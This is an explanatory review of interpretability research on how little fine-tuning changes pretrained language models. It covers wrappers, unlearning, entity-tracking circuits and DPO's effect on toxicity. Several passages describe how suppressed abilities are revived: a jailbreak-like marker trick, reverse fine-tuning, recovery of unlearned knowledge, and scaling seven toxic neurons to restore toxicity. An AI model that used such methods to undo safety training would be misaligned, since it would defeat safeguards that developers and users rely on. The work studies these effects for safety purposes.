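# Mechanistic evidence on how little fine-tuning changes a pretrained language model

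## Base models, fine-tuned models and how researchers compare them

Developers train large language models in two stages before releasing them to the public. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. In post-training, developers train the same network further, on far less data, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, have compared models before and after post-training to see what changed. Many report that post-training adds a small change on top of mechanisms the network learned in pretraining. This matters in practice because if safety training only stops a model from using an unwanted ability, without removing it, further training or a clever prompt may bring the ability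 back.

### From base model to chat model

A base model has had only pretraining, and it continues the text it is given. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, teaching material by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares how two models responded to "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also named Bush, but then gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

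Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on narrower data or a new objective. Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into a chat model. Three of these stages are common across developers.

Most fine-tuning recipes start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, lists three differences from pretraining. The text comes as pairs of an instruction and a good response, special template tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins, and only errors on the response count towards the training signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and widens the gap between the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. In reinforcement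 learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is right.

Pretraining and fine-tuning are less distinct than they were. Many developers now end pretraining with "mid-training" on a smaller, cleaner body of text, often heavy in mathematics and code, and Lambert says in a lecture that this has made base models more flexible. A recent base model has therefore already been refined more than the word "base" suggests.

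### What happens when a model reads a prompt

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each prompt, with one vector for every layer and token position. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

Suppose a user sends a chat model the sentence about the president in 2006. The software adds the template tokens, splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through several dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a second step transforms each position separately. After some layers, the vector at "was" may combine enough information from "president", "United States" and "2006" to look up a name. The model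 computes its prediction from the last position, which here is the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If *h* is the final vector at that position and *W* is the output matrix, then *Wh* contains one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, "George" gets the highest one, and the process repeats with "George" added to the text.

Each token in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that information about a text can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. In a chat prompt those positions include the template tokens, so post-training can change the answer by changing the processing at those tokens, without changing how the model encodes the user's sentence.

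### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations from a given layer and token position to detect some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present at that layer and position, but the model may not use it. In Laubrock's experiments, probes separated human-written from AI-written texts well in models whose own answers did not separate them well.

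Interventions on a model's activations give more direct evidence of what causes its behaviour. Many properties vary along a direction in activation space, which researchers often find by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Steering adds a multiple of that direction *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. Ablation removes the component of *h* along *v*, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* when *v* has length one. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, the model was relying on that direction or on something entangled with it. Steering gives weaker evidence, because a large enough α can produce activations that no real prompt would.

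Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the clean prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the second premise of the corrupt prompt is about Q instead of B. The researcher stores the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupt prompt and overwrites one component at a time with its stored value. Components that restore the answer "C" belong to the circuit, the set of parts that computes the conclusion. The same method works between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because they share an architecture and the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Model stitching is a coarser variant that joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. Crosscoders also compare the two models, by learning a shared dictionary of features from both at once.

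These tools matter partly because comparing outputs can mislead. A base model is trained to predict likely text, and likely text includes wrong answers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that shows a mistaken solution in order to explain the mistake. A base model trained on such pages may follow "Answer:" with the wrong option and a good explanation of why it is wrong. So when a base model fails a test that a chat model passes, this is weak evidence that the base model lacks the ability and that post-training supplied it.

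### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea that post-training adds little a name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which already learned formats to use when interacting with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, 750 from community forums and other existing collections of text and 250 that they wrote or selected by hand. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

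If little data suffices, the ability was probably already there, but that evidence is indirect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the models token by token. They let a chat model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three model pairs, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues also tested prompting without changing any weights. Given a system prompt and three worked examples in a polished style, strong base models matched or beat chat versions such as Mistral-7b-Instruct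 and Llama-2-70b-chat on the paper's set of 1,000 instructions.

The token count overstates how similar the base model is to the chat model, because at each position the base model reads a prefix that the chat model wrote. Once an answer has opened with thanks and a clear first sentence, both models would continue in much the same way. Rare changes can also have large effects. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, repeated the comparison for RL on mathematics. In one trained model, over 98% of positions showed almost no shift from the base model. Yet when the team let the base model write and replaced about 38 tokens per answer with the RL model's choices, accuracy on a set of contest problems rose from 8% to 25%, matching the RL model. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into the RL model's answers undid the gain. SFT produced denser shifts than RL on the same measure,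 so the sparseness Lin and colleagues found is not constant across fine-tuning methods.

Another problem is that human and machine judges can reward style over correct reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics examples. The first model solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems and the second solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time. With more training data, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling, so Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They grant that the model may have been learning to apply reasoning abilities it already had rather than acquiring new ones, and accuracy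 scores alone cannot distinguish between the two.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They retrained only the output matrix of a base model to imitate the chat model. For Llama 2, this captured the chat model's style and removed all unsafe and toxic answers from their tests, but it recovered on average only 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

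*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent restatement of the hypothesis, replacing "superficial" with a quantity. It defines *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task *T* when it has access to the weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the methods behind LIMA's and Lin's results are two ways of finding short programs. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program given a pretrained model but a very long one without it. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, took the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on school mathematics. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and far longer programs hardly improved on that. Quick gains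 and slow saturation had looked like evidence for opposite sides, but both appear on the same curve as program length increases.

The same measurements show the effect of full post-training on SmolLM3, a small model. The pretrained version needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits improved the score little. But the best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data included training problems for that test. All their program lengths are upper bounds, since nobody can compute the true shortest program.

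Other 2026 work offers some support for the hypothesis in reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a one-billion-parameter model, a minimal dose of SFT teaches the form of an answer and RL then improves the reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the success of fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining did not supply. But that experiment shows only that one strong base model was already close to the ability, and it provides little evidence about what longer training could build. Overall, the evidence contradicts the claim that post-training teaches only style, but supports the weaker claim that pretraining supplies most of the information a chat model uses.

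### Four senses of a thin change

None of these tests settles what changed inside the model, and writers who call fine-tuning minimal, shallow or superficial can mean at least four different things. The weight update ΔW, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, may be small relative to the weights themselves. It may have low rank, meaning that it acts along few independent directions. It may be confined to a few components, such as one layer or a handful of neurons. Or the fine-tuned model may rely on features that the base model already had, and differ only in when and how strongly it uses them.

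A change to a model's weights can be small by one measure and large by another. In a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns whose entries are all about 0.03 in magnitude, randomly raising or lowering every entry by 0.001 makes a change only about 3% of the original in size. That change still alters a million numbers and almost certainly has the full rank of 1,000. A different update multiplies a column of 1,000 random +1s and -1s by a row of 1,000 more and scales the result by 0.03. This update is as large as the original matrix but has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change. Overwriting one layer out of forty with fresh random numbers confines the change to that layer, where it is both large and of full rank.

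The size and rank of an update do not determine whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's features. A rank-one update detects one direction in its input and writes one direction into its output. If the base model already represents French text along that output direction, fine-tuning has made an existing feature activate in new circumstances. The feature is new if no part of the base model used that direction and later layers have learned to respond to it. Researchers have to study activations to distinguish the two cases.

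Program length, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, matches none of the four. A program that stores a few training examples and reruns the fine-tuning is short, but the update it produces may change every weight. Other researchers have compressed weight updates to one bit per parameter and taken this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, that is still three billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest fine-tuning dataset in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments. The location of the changed weights can also mislead. Laubrock found that post-training left the representation of a text mostly intact, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But in the two models he traced stage by stage, the weights responsible were in the early layers, far from the output.

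### Three accounts of what happens to an ability

Researchers still disagree about what happens to an ability that fine-tuning seems to remove. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, set out three possibilities. Suppose developers take a base model that can write both frightening and gentle stories and fine-tune it until it writes only gentle ones. The model may have learned a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of the old ability that blocks or inverts its output. Training may instead have deleted the ability. Or it may have strengthened the competing ability, so that the model writes gentle stories on nearly every prompt while the machinery for frightening ones remains unused.

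The wrapper, deletion and amplification hypotheses look identical on ordinary prompts but predict different results when researchers intervene. If training added a wrapper, a probe should still find the old ability's output at some intermediate layer, and removing the few parts that form the wrapper should restore the behaviour. If training deleted the ability, the probe should fail, and retraining should take about as long as teaching the ability the first time. If amplification is correct, a strong enough prompt for a frightening story should still produce one, and there should be no blocking component to remove.

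Comparisons between base and fine-tuned models depend heavily on what counts as having an ability. Jain and colleagues say a model has an ability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right result across the relevant inputs, so a model can have an ability that never shows in its output. A sceptic can object that the readout did part of the computation, by combining information that the model itself never combined. This objection is hard to answer for a commercial model, because nobody has a full list of what it learned in pretraining. It has less force for a model small enough that the experimenter could deliberately train the ability into it.

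## Small synthetic models trained to count and tell stories

Jain and colleagues avoided that problem by training small models to have a skill they could specify exactly. They then fine-tuned the models on a task that replaced or discouraged the skill, and looked for it inside the models. In most runs they found it largely intact under a wrapper. This finding depends a good deal on how they set up the fine-tuning, and some of their runs gave different results.

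### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each prompt into an identifier, which tells the model what to do, and the data it should do it to. In "count a: c a b a", the identifier is "count a" and the data is the string of letters. A capability is a function from data to correct answers, which here returns 2. A model has the capability if a linear readout gives the correct answer for every prompt with that identifier. The definition covers only a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

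Fine-tuning can build on an existing capability *f* by applying a further function *g* to its result, which gives *g*∘*f*. The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if *g*∘*f* is right on every fine-tuning example and on everything else the task might include. It is weakly relevant if *g*∘*f* is right on every fine-tuning example only because of some quirk in those examples. For a model that has to continue a film review in the same mood, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant. Such words often go with complaints, but a favourable review can also begin "The movie was definitely not bad".

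The function *g* is called a wrapper when researchers can trace it to particular neurons or layers, usually in the later half of the model. If they remove those parts and the model performs its old task again, Jain and colleagues say the capability has been revived.

### Adding one to the wrong count

In their main example, Jain and colleagues took a model that counts the letter a and fine-tuned it to count b instead, on strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could answer correctly on these strings without counting b, by using its old capability to count a and a wrapper that adds one. For a string with seven a's and eight b's, this shortcut gives the correct answer, 8, but it also gives 8 for a string with seven a's and twelve b's. Accuracy on strings like those in the fine-tuning set therefore cannot distinguish the shortcut from real counting, so Jain and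 colleagues also tested the models on strings without the correlation.

The experiments varied the share of fine-tuning strings that had the correlation, from none to all, and how often pretraining prompts required counting b. When b made up 0.1% of the counting prompts, the model learned to count a but not b, so this capability was only weakly relevant to the new task. When b made up 10% or 30%, the model could count b before fine-tuning.

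When b was rare in pretraining, the model counted it correctly 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on strings that all had the correlation, it scored 100% on new strings with the correlation and 0% on strings without it. When only 80% of the fine-tuning strings had the correlation, the model learned mostly real counting and scored 85.7% on strings without it. Models that could already count b also learned the shortcut. One that had seen b in 10% of its counting prompts started at 99.9% and fell to 3.6% on strings without the correlation after fully correlated fine-tuning. It stayed at 99.4% when a fifth of the fine-tuning strings lacked the correlation.

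### Three kinds of model

Jain and colleagues ran versions of this experiment on two kinds of model. They made the simpler kind with Tracr, a library that compiles a written program directly into the weights of a small transformer. Because a compiled model isn't trained, its mechanism is known exactly, and in the counting model every position attends to the a's. The other kind, with about 3 million parameters, learned to count from data, as a language model would. They trained it on five counting and indexing tasks, using strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols step by step into longer strings.

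Jain and colleagues also trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to get closer to ordinary language. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. After pretraining, the models could write coherent stories with the requested features. The researchers then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists.

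### Finding the old count inside the new model

They applied four tests: pruning, probing, inspection of attention maps, and further training on the original task.

To prune the models, they used gradients to estimate which neurons most increased the error at counting a, then set those neurons to zero without retraining. In grammar models with weak relevance and a small fine-tuning learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a but lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task. In the compiled model, zeroing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a by over 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it had not just settled on one common number.

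This is the most direct evidence for a wrapper, since setting a few neurons to zero can hardly create a counting mechanism that was not already there. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on the old task, so the result shows that a few neurons were enough to block the old answer, but not that fine-tuning changed only those neurons.

Probing results were similar. Probes could usually recover the number of a's from the output of each of the grammar model's six blocks, and their accuracy rose through the blocks much as it did in the pretrained model. In the main experiments, they did worse only when relevance was weak and the higher of the two learning rates was used. The compiled model's attention maps showed that it still attended to a after fine-tuning at a small learning rate, even though its task was now to count b.

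Jain and colleagues also tried harsher fine-tuning, training the model to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's. This penalised the old answer directly, yet in most runs the probes could still recover the number of a's from the activations.

Another variation imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. During pretraining, three markers all meant "count". One, the general marker, appeared with every letter, and the other two appeared only with the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b using only the general marker. Afterwards the model failed to count a when the prompt used the general marker, but counted it perfectly with either of the other two, provided pretraining had included enough prompts about b. Probes still found the number of a's in the middle layers on prompts with the general marker.

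### Retraining on the original task

In reverse fine-tuning, researchers retrain the fine-tuned model on its original task and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns. The control in the counting experiments was a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and was learning to count a for the first time.

The fine-tuned grammar model took about 100 to 1,000 steps to count a's well again when b's had been common in pretraining, and about 3,000 when they had been rare. The control took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger of two learning rates. This is a demanding control, because a model that can count b's already has most of what it needs to count a's. But the advantage over the control was smallest when b's had been rare (the weak-relevance case), which is also where pruning gave the clearest evidence for a wrapper.

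The control for the story models was a model pretrained on data without twists. Jain and colleagues discouraged twists in the other models in three ways. Filtering meant fine-tuning only on stories without twists. Randomisation also added the instruction "Twist" to stories that had none, and mix and match put the label "Twist" on stories with foreshadowing. They then trained every model on stories that all had twists, and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier to estimate how many of the generated stories contained a twist.

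| Training before the reversal | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, larger learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix and match, larger learning rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, smaller learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
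| Filtering and mix and match, smaller learning rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left most twists in place, so there was little to recover. Randomisation gives the fairest comparison because it lowered the rate to 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps, the two models trained with randomisation wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. By step 3,000 the control had reached 81% and the difference was gone.

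These percentages are also rough. All but one are rounded multiples of one-sixteenth, which would fit a sample of about 16 stories per cell. In that case, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The classifier was right 92% of the time on held-out stories, so some of the 12% it found in the control at step 0 may be classification errors.

The models' prediction error on stories with twists is a steadier measure. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a lower error than the control ever did, so something useful from pretraining had survived. Probes also detected twists nearly as well after fine-tuning as before, and better than in the control, although recognising a twist in a finished story is easier than writing one.

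### Where the wrapper account breaks down

Larger learning rates did change the underlying computation. In the compiled counting model, fine-tuning at 10⁻² with no planted correlation made the network attend to b while still attending to a, and reverse fine-tuning could restore the old skill. After fine-tuning at 10⁻¹, reverse fine-tuning did not restore it. In a second compiled model, which sorted letters and then picked out the fifth largest, every learning rate except the smallest, 10⁻⁴, distorted the sorting step that the rest of the program relied on.

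The grammar models were more robust but showed the same tendency. At the highest fine-tuning learning rate, 10⁻⁴, probes recovered the number of a's less accurately, especially when relevance was weak. Pruning found a wrapper at that rate only when all the fine-tuning strings had the correlation. When none of them did, the model that had barely seen b in pretraining improved from 27.1% to 100% accuracy at counting b on uncorrelated strings, so fine-tuning had taught it something new. Its accuracy at counting a fell to 9.5%. But models fine-tuned at this rate quickly relearned to count a, which suggests that the old ability had weakened but not disappeared.

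Jain and colleagues defend their focus on small learning rates by pointing out that practitioners usually fine-tune at rates ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. This argument is reasonable for short fine-tuning runs but less convincing for long post-training runs, because many small updates can add up.

The correlation is a more serious limitation, because Jain and colleagues built it into the data themselves. They chose a shortcut that needed only one addition on top of the old skill, and no training example contradicted it in the fully correlated runs, so it is not surprising that gradient descent found it. When the old skill was strongly relevant, they interpret the results as fine-tuning mostly amplifying its use, which fits the amplification hypothesis and not the wrapper hypothesis. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper when a simple transformation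 of an old ability fits the new data. They don't show how often the data used to train real assistants offers such a shortcut, which researchers have to find out by tracing circuits in real language models.

The pretrained ability is also unusually easy to define in a small model. A string has one correct count of a's, and a probe's output can be checked against it. A large model's ability to write persuasively or give medical advice cannot be checked so exactly. It probably draws on many overlapping mechanisms, and fine-tuning could damage only some of them.

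### How long a suppressed ability lasts

The most informative follow-up measures how the old ability changes as fine-tuning continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings from a layered grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of these expansions, with no penalty for using the others. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but they could still interpret them in a prompt for orders of magnitude more steps before that ability also decayed.

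Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. A weight that the data keep pushing in the same direction moves about η*t* in *t* steps, while one pushed by random noise moves only about η√*t* because the pushes partly cancel. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes about *d*/η steps under steady pressure but (*d*/η)² steps under noise. Halving the learning rate should double the time needed to suppress a behaviour and quadruple the time needed to erase the representation behind it.

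Results at three learning rates matched both predictions. Luo and colleagues also changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of continuations that were already unlikely enough. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which suggests that accumulated noise, not continued suppression, caused the decay. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented the decay.

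This helps to explain why Jain and colleagues found that abilities stayed intact at small learning rates but were damaged at larger ones. For the same number of steps, increasing the learning rate η tenfold brings erasure a hundred times closer. The calculation applies more to the grammar and story models than to the compiled ones, which they fine-tuned with a different optimiser.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in natural language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. When they stopped fine-tuning at step 100 and reintroduced French, the model recovered almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model that had only seen English. One thousand steps is about 33 million tokens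 of English, or 1% of the amount used in pretraining. The experiment supports the wrapper account early in fine-tuning and the deletion account later. How far this extends to larger models is uncertain. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where fine-tuning removed certain code-formatting styles, the two stages were distinct only in some cases.

### Removed abilities in larger models

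Most tests on larger models concern unlearning, which covers fine-tuning methods meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Because these methods target the knowledge directly, any knowledge that remains after them would probably remain after ordinary fine-tuning too.

In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers unlearned a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model until it answered none of the questions about them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of those questions and tested it on the rest. Much of the missing knowledge came back, though the model could not have learned the test answers from the retraining data. With most unlearning methods, some of the knowledge returned even after retraining on harmless data.

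In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found both reversible and irreversible forgetting in models with 6 and 7 billion parameters. After a single unlearning request, brief fine-tuning usually restored the removed knowledge, and the models' internal representations had hardly changed. Retraining on the removed text restored the knowledge fastest, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because it also teaches the text again. Retraining on related or even unrelated text also helped, though more slowly. After a series of unlearning requests, some models lost both the targeted knowledge and much else, and retraining did not restore it. Only one case looked like permanent removal of the targeted knowledge alone.

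A few researchers report unlearning methods that are harder to reverse. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) describes one that kept accuracy on the removed material near chance through five rounds of retraining on similar data. With most competing methods, accuracy had begun to recover after one round. The evidence so far comes from the developers' own tests, and an attacker could train for longer or on different data.

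The best standard of comparison is a model that never learned the material, as in the story experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and excluded it from what their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, learned in pretraining. These models were ten times more robust to fine-tuning meant to teach the medical ability than models treated with a leading unlearning method. They cite O'Brien and colleagues, who found a similar tenfold advantage for a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model over the best post-training safeguards. If unlearning had deleted the knowledge, the unlearned and filtered models should have been about equally hard to retrain.

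## Entity tracking, toxicity and sycophancy traced before and after tuning

In a real language model, researchers have to find the mechanism behind a behaviour before they can check what fine-tuning did to it, because nobody planted a known shortcut in the training data. They have done this for a few narrow behaviours, including tracking objects in boxes, using toxic language and agreeing with a user's wrong answer. In each case the base model already had a working mechanism, and fine-tuning changed how strongly the model used it. But follow-up work has found changes outside the mechanisms first identified, and in the toxicity case those changes explain most of the effect.

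### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can make it better at tracking which object a text says is in which box. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues traced this improvement in LLaMA-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). In a shortened version of their task, the model should complete "The key is in Box F. The cup is in Box Q. Box F contains the" with "key". The real prompts had seven boxes, so guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The description names the object first, while the sentence to be completed names the box first, so the model can't simply match that sentence to an identical earlier phrase.

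"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compared LLaMA-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat was fine-tuned on arithmetic through a LoRA adapter, which forces the weight update to have low rank, and FLoat was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data without that restriction.

Each attention step in a transformer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and read from different earlier positions. Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that matter for the task. For every prompt, they made a noise version with different boxes, objects and questions. They then ran LLaMA on the original prompt but replaced the signal along one path, from one head to another or to the output, with its value from the noise version. A path's score was (*p*<sub>patch</sub> − *p*<sub>org</sub>)/*p*<sub>org</sub>,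 where *p* is the probability of the correct object, so a strongly negative score means the model relied on that path. They started with the heads that feed the output directly and worked backwards. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, the circuit had 72 heads, counting each head once for every position where it acts.

In the circuit's first step, Structure Reader heads at the first "F" gather information about the surrounding phrase. Position Detector heads at the "F" in the question then compute the right object's position in the list. Position Transmitter heads move this information to the last token, where Value Fetcher heads use it to find the object and copy it to the output. LLaMA therefore passes along the object's position, rather than the object itself, until the final step. Prakash and colleagues tested this by inserting the position heads' activations from a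 prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first. The model then tended to output the third object.

To see whether the fine-tuned models used the same circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average output. They later repeated the whole search in Goat and tested the circuit they found there the same way.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | LLaMA's circuit alone | Goat's circuit alone |
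|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 79% |

LLaMA's circuit reached 73% in Goat without any adjustment, while random sets of heads of the same size scored almost nothing. Since 73% is higher than the full LLaMA model's accuracy, fine-tuning must have improved how these heads work together. The other nine points of Goat's 16-point gain depend on other heads. Goat's own circuit has 175 heads and includes 54 of LLaMA's 72, so fine-tuning brought in many heads that the first search had not picked out. According to Prakash and colleagues, the added heads perform the same four functions as the original ones.

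Goat's circuit also raises LLaMA's accuracy from 66% to 77% without changing LLaMA's weights. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of LLaMA's heads work against the correct answer, and that averaging them out removes the interference. If so, the base model was already capable of much of the improvement. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can amplify an existing circuit, though tuning may do so partly by suppressing other parts of the model.

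Prakash and colleagues then patched the outputs of chosen heads from Goat into LLaMA on the same prompt to find which step had improved. Patching the Value Fetcher heads raised LLaMA to Goat's full accuracy, and patching the Position Transmitter heads produced a substantial part of the gain. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. The two gains overlap and should not be added together, because the Value Fetcher heads come last and their outputs already include any improvement in earlier heads. The full recovery shows that the gain passes through the Value Fetcher heads, but not that fine-tuning changed them more than the others. It also shows that LLaMA can use Goat's activations directly, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes objects and positions.

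Only arithmetic training helped here. Vicuna's accuracy hardly changed, so it provides little evidence about how conversational post-training improves an ability.

### Toxic words after DPO

Developers often use post-training to suppress a behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what this does to the mechanism that produced the behaviour. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words, trained the model with DPO to be less toxic, and then examined the same parts again.

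They focused on the MLP, the step in each layer that transforms every position separately. Each of its neurons has a key vector **k**<sub>*i*</sub>, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, which determines what it adds to the model's running activation. For an input **x**, the MLP adds Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>**v**<sub>*i*</sub>, where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ(**k**<sub>*i*</sub>·**x**) and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

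Lee and colleagues trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments, then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix shows which words the vector makes more likely. One vector in layer 19 promoted swear words, and one in layer 12 promoted insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant". When they subtracted a multiple of the layer 19 vector from the final activations, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

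The DPO training data paired ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every part of the model compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

The toxic neurons had instead become less active. DPO had shifted the activations that reach them, so **k**<sub>*i*</sub>·**x** was lower on prompts that used to trigger them. Lee and colleagues describe this shift as an offset that lets the model bypass the regions of activation space where toxic neurons switch on.

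The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still produce it because GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations when they are inactive. Suppose the offset points along **d**, and a neuron with an activation of −0.1 has its value vector shifted by −0.01**d**. The neuron now contributes an extra 0.001**d**, in the same direction as the offset. Each contribution is negligible, but each layer has 4,096 neurons, so many small contributions can add up.

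Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten to show that the neurons still worked. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. This is strong evidence that DPO left the model able to produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed that ability, because boosting toxic neurons tenfold might make a model toxic however DPO had worked.

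This result differs from the late, localised wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DPO makes small, distributed changes because its objective penalises departures from the original model, a penalty that ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

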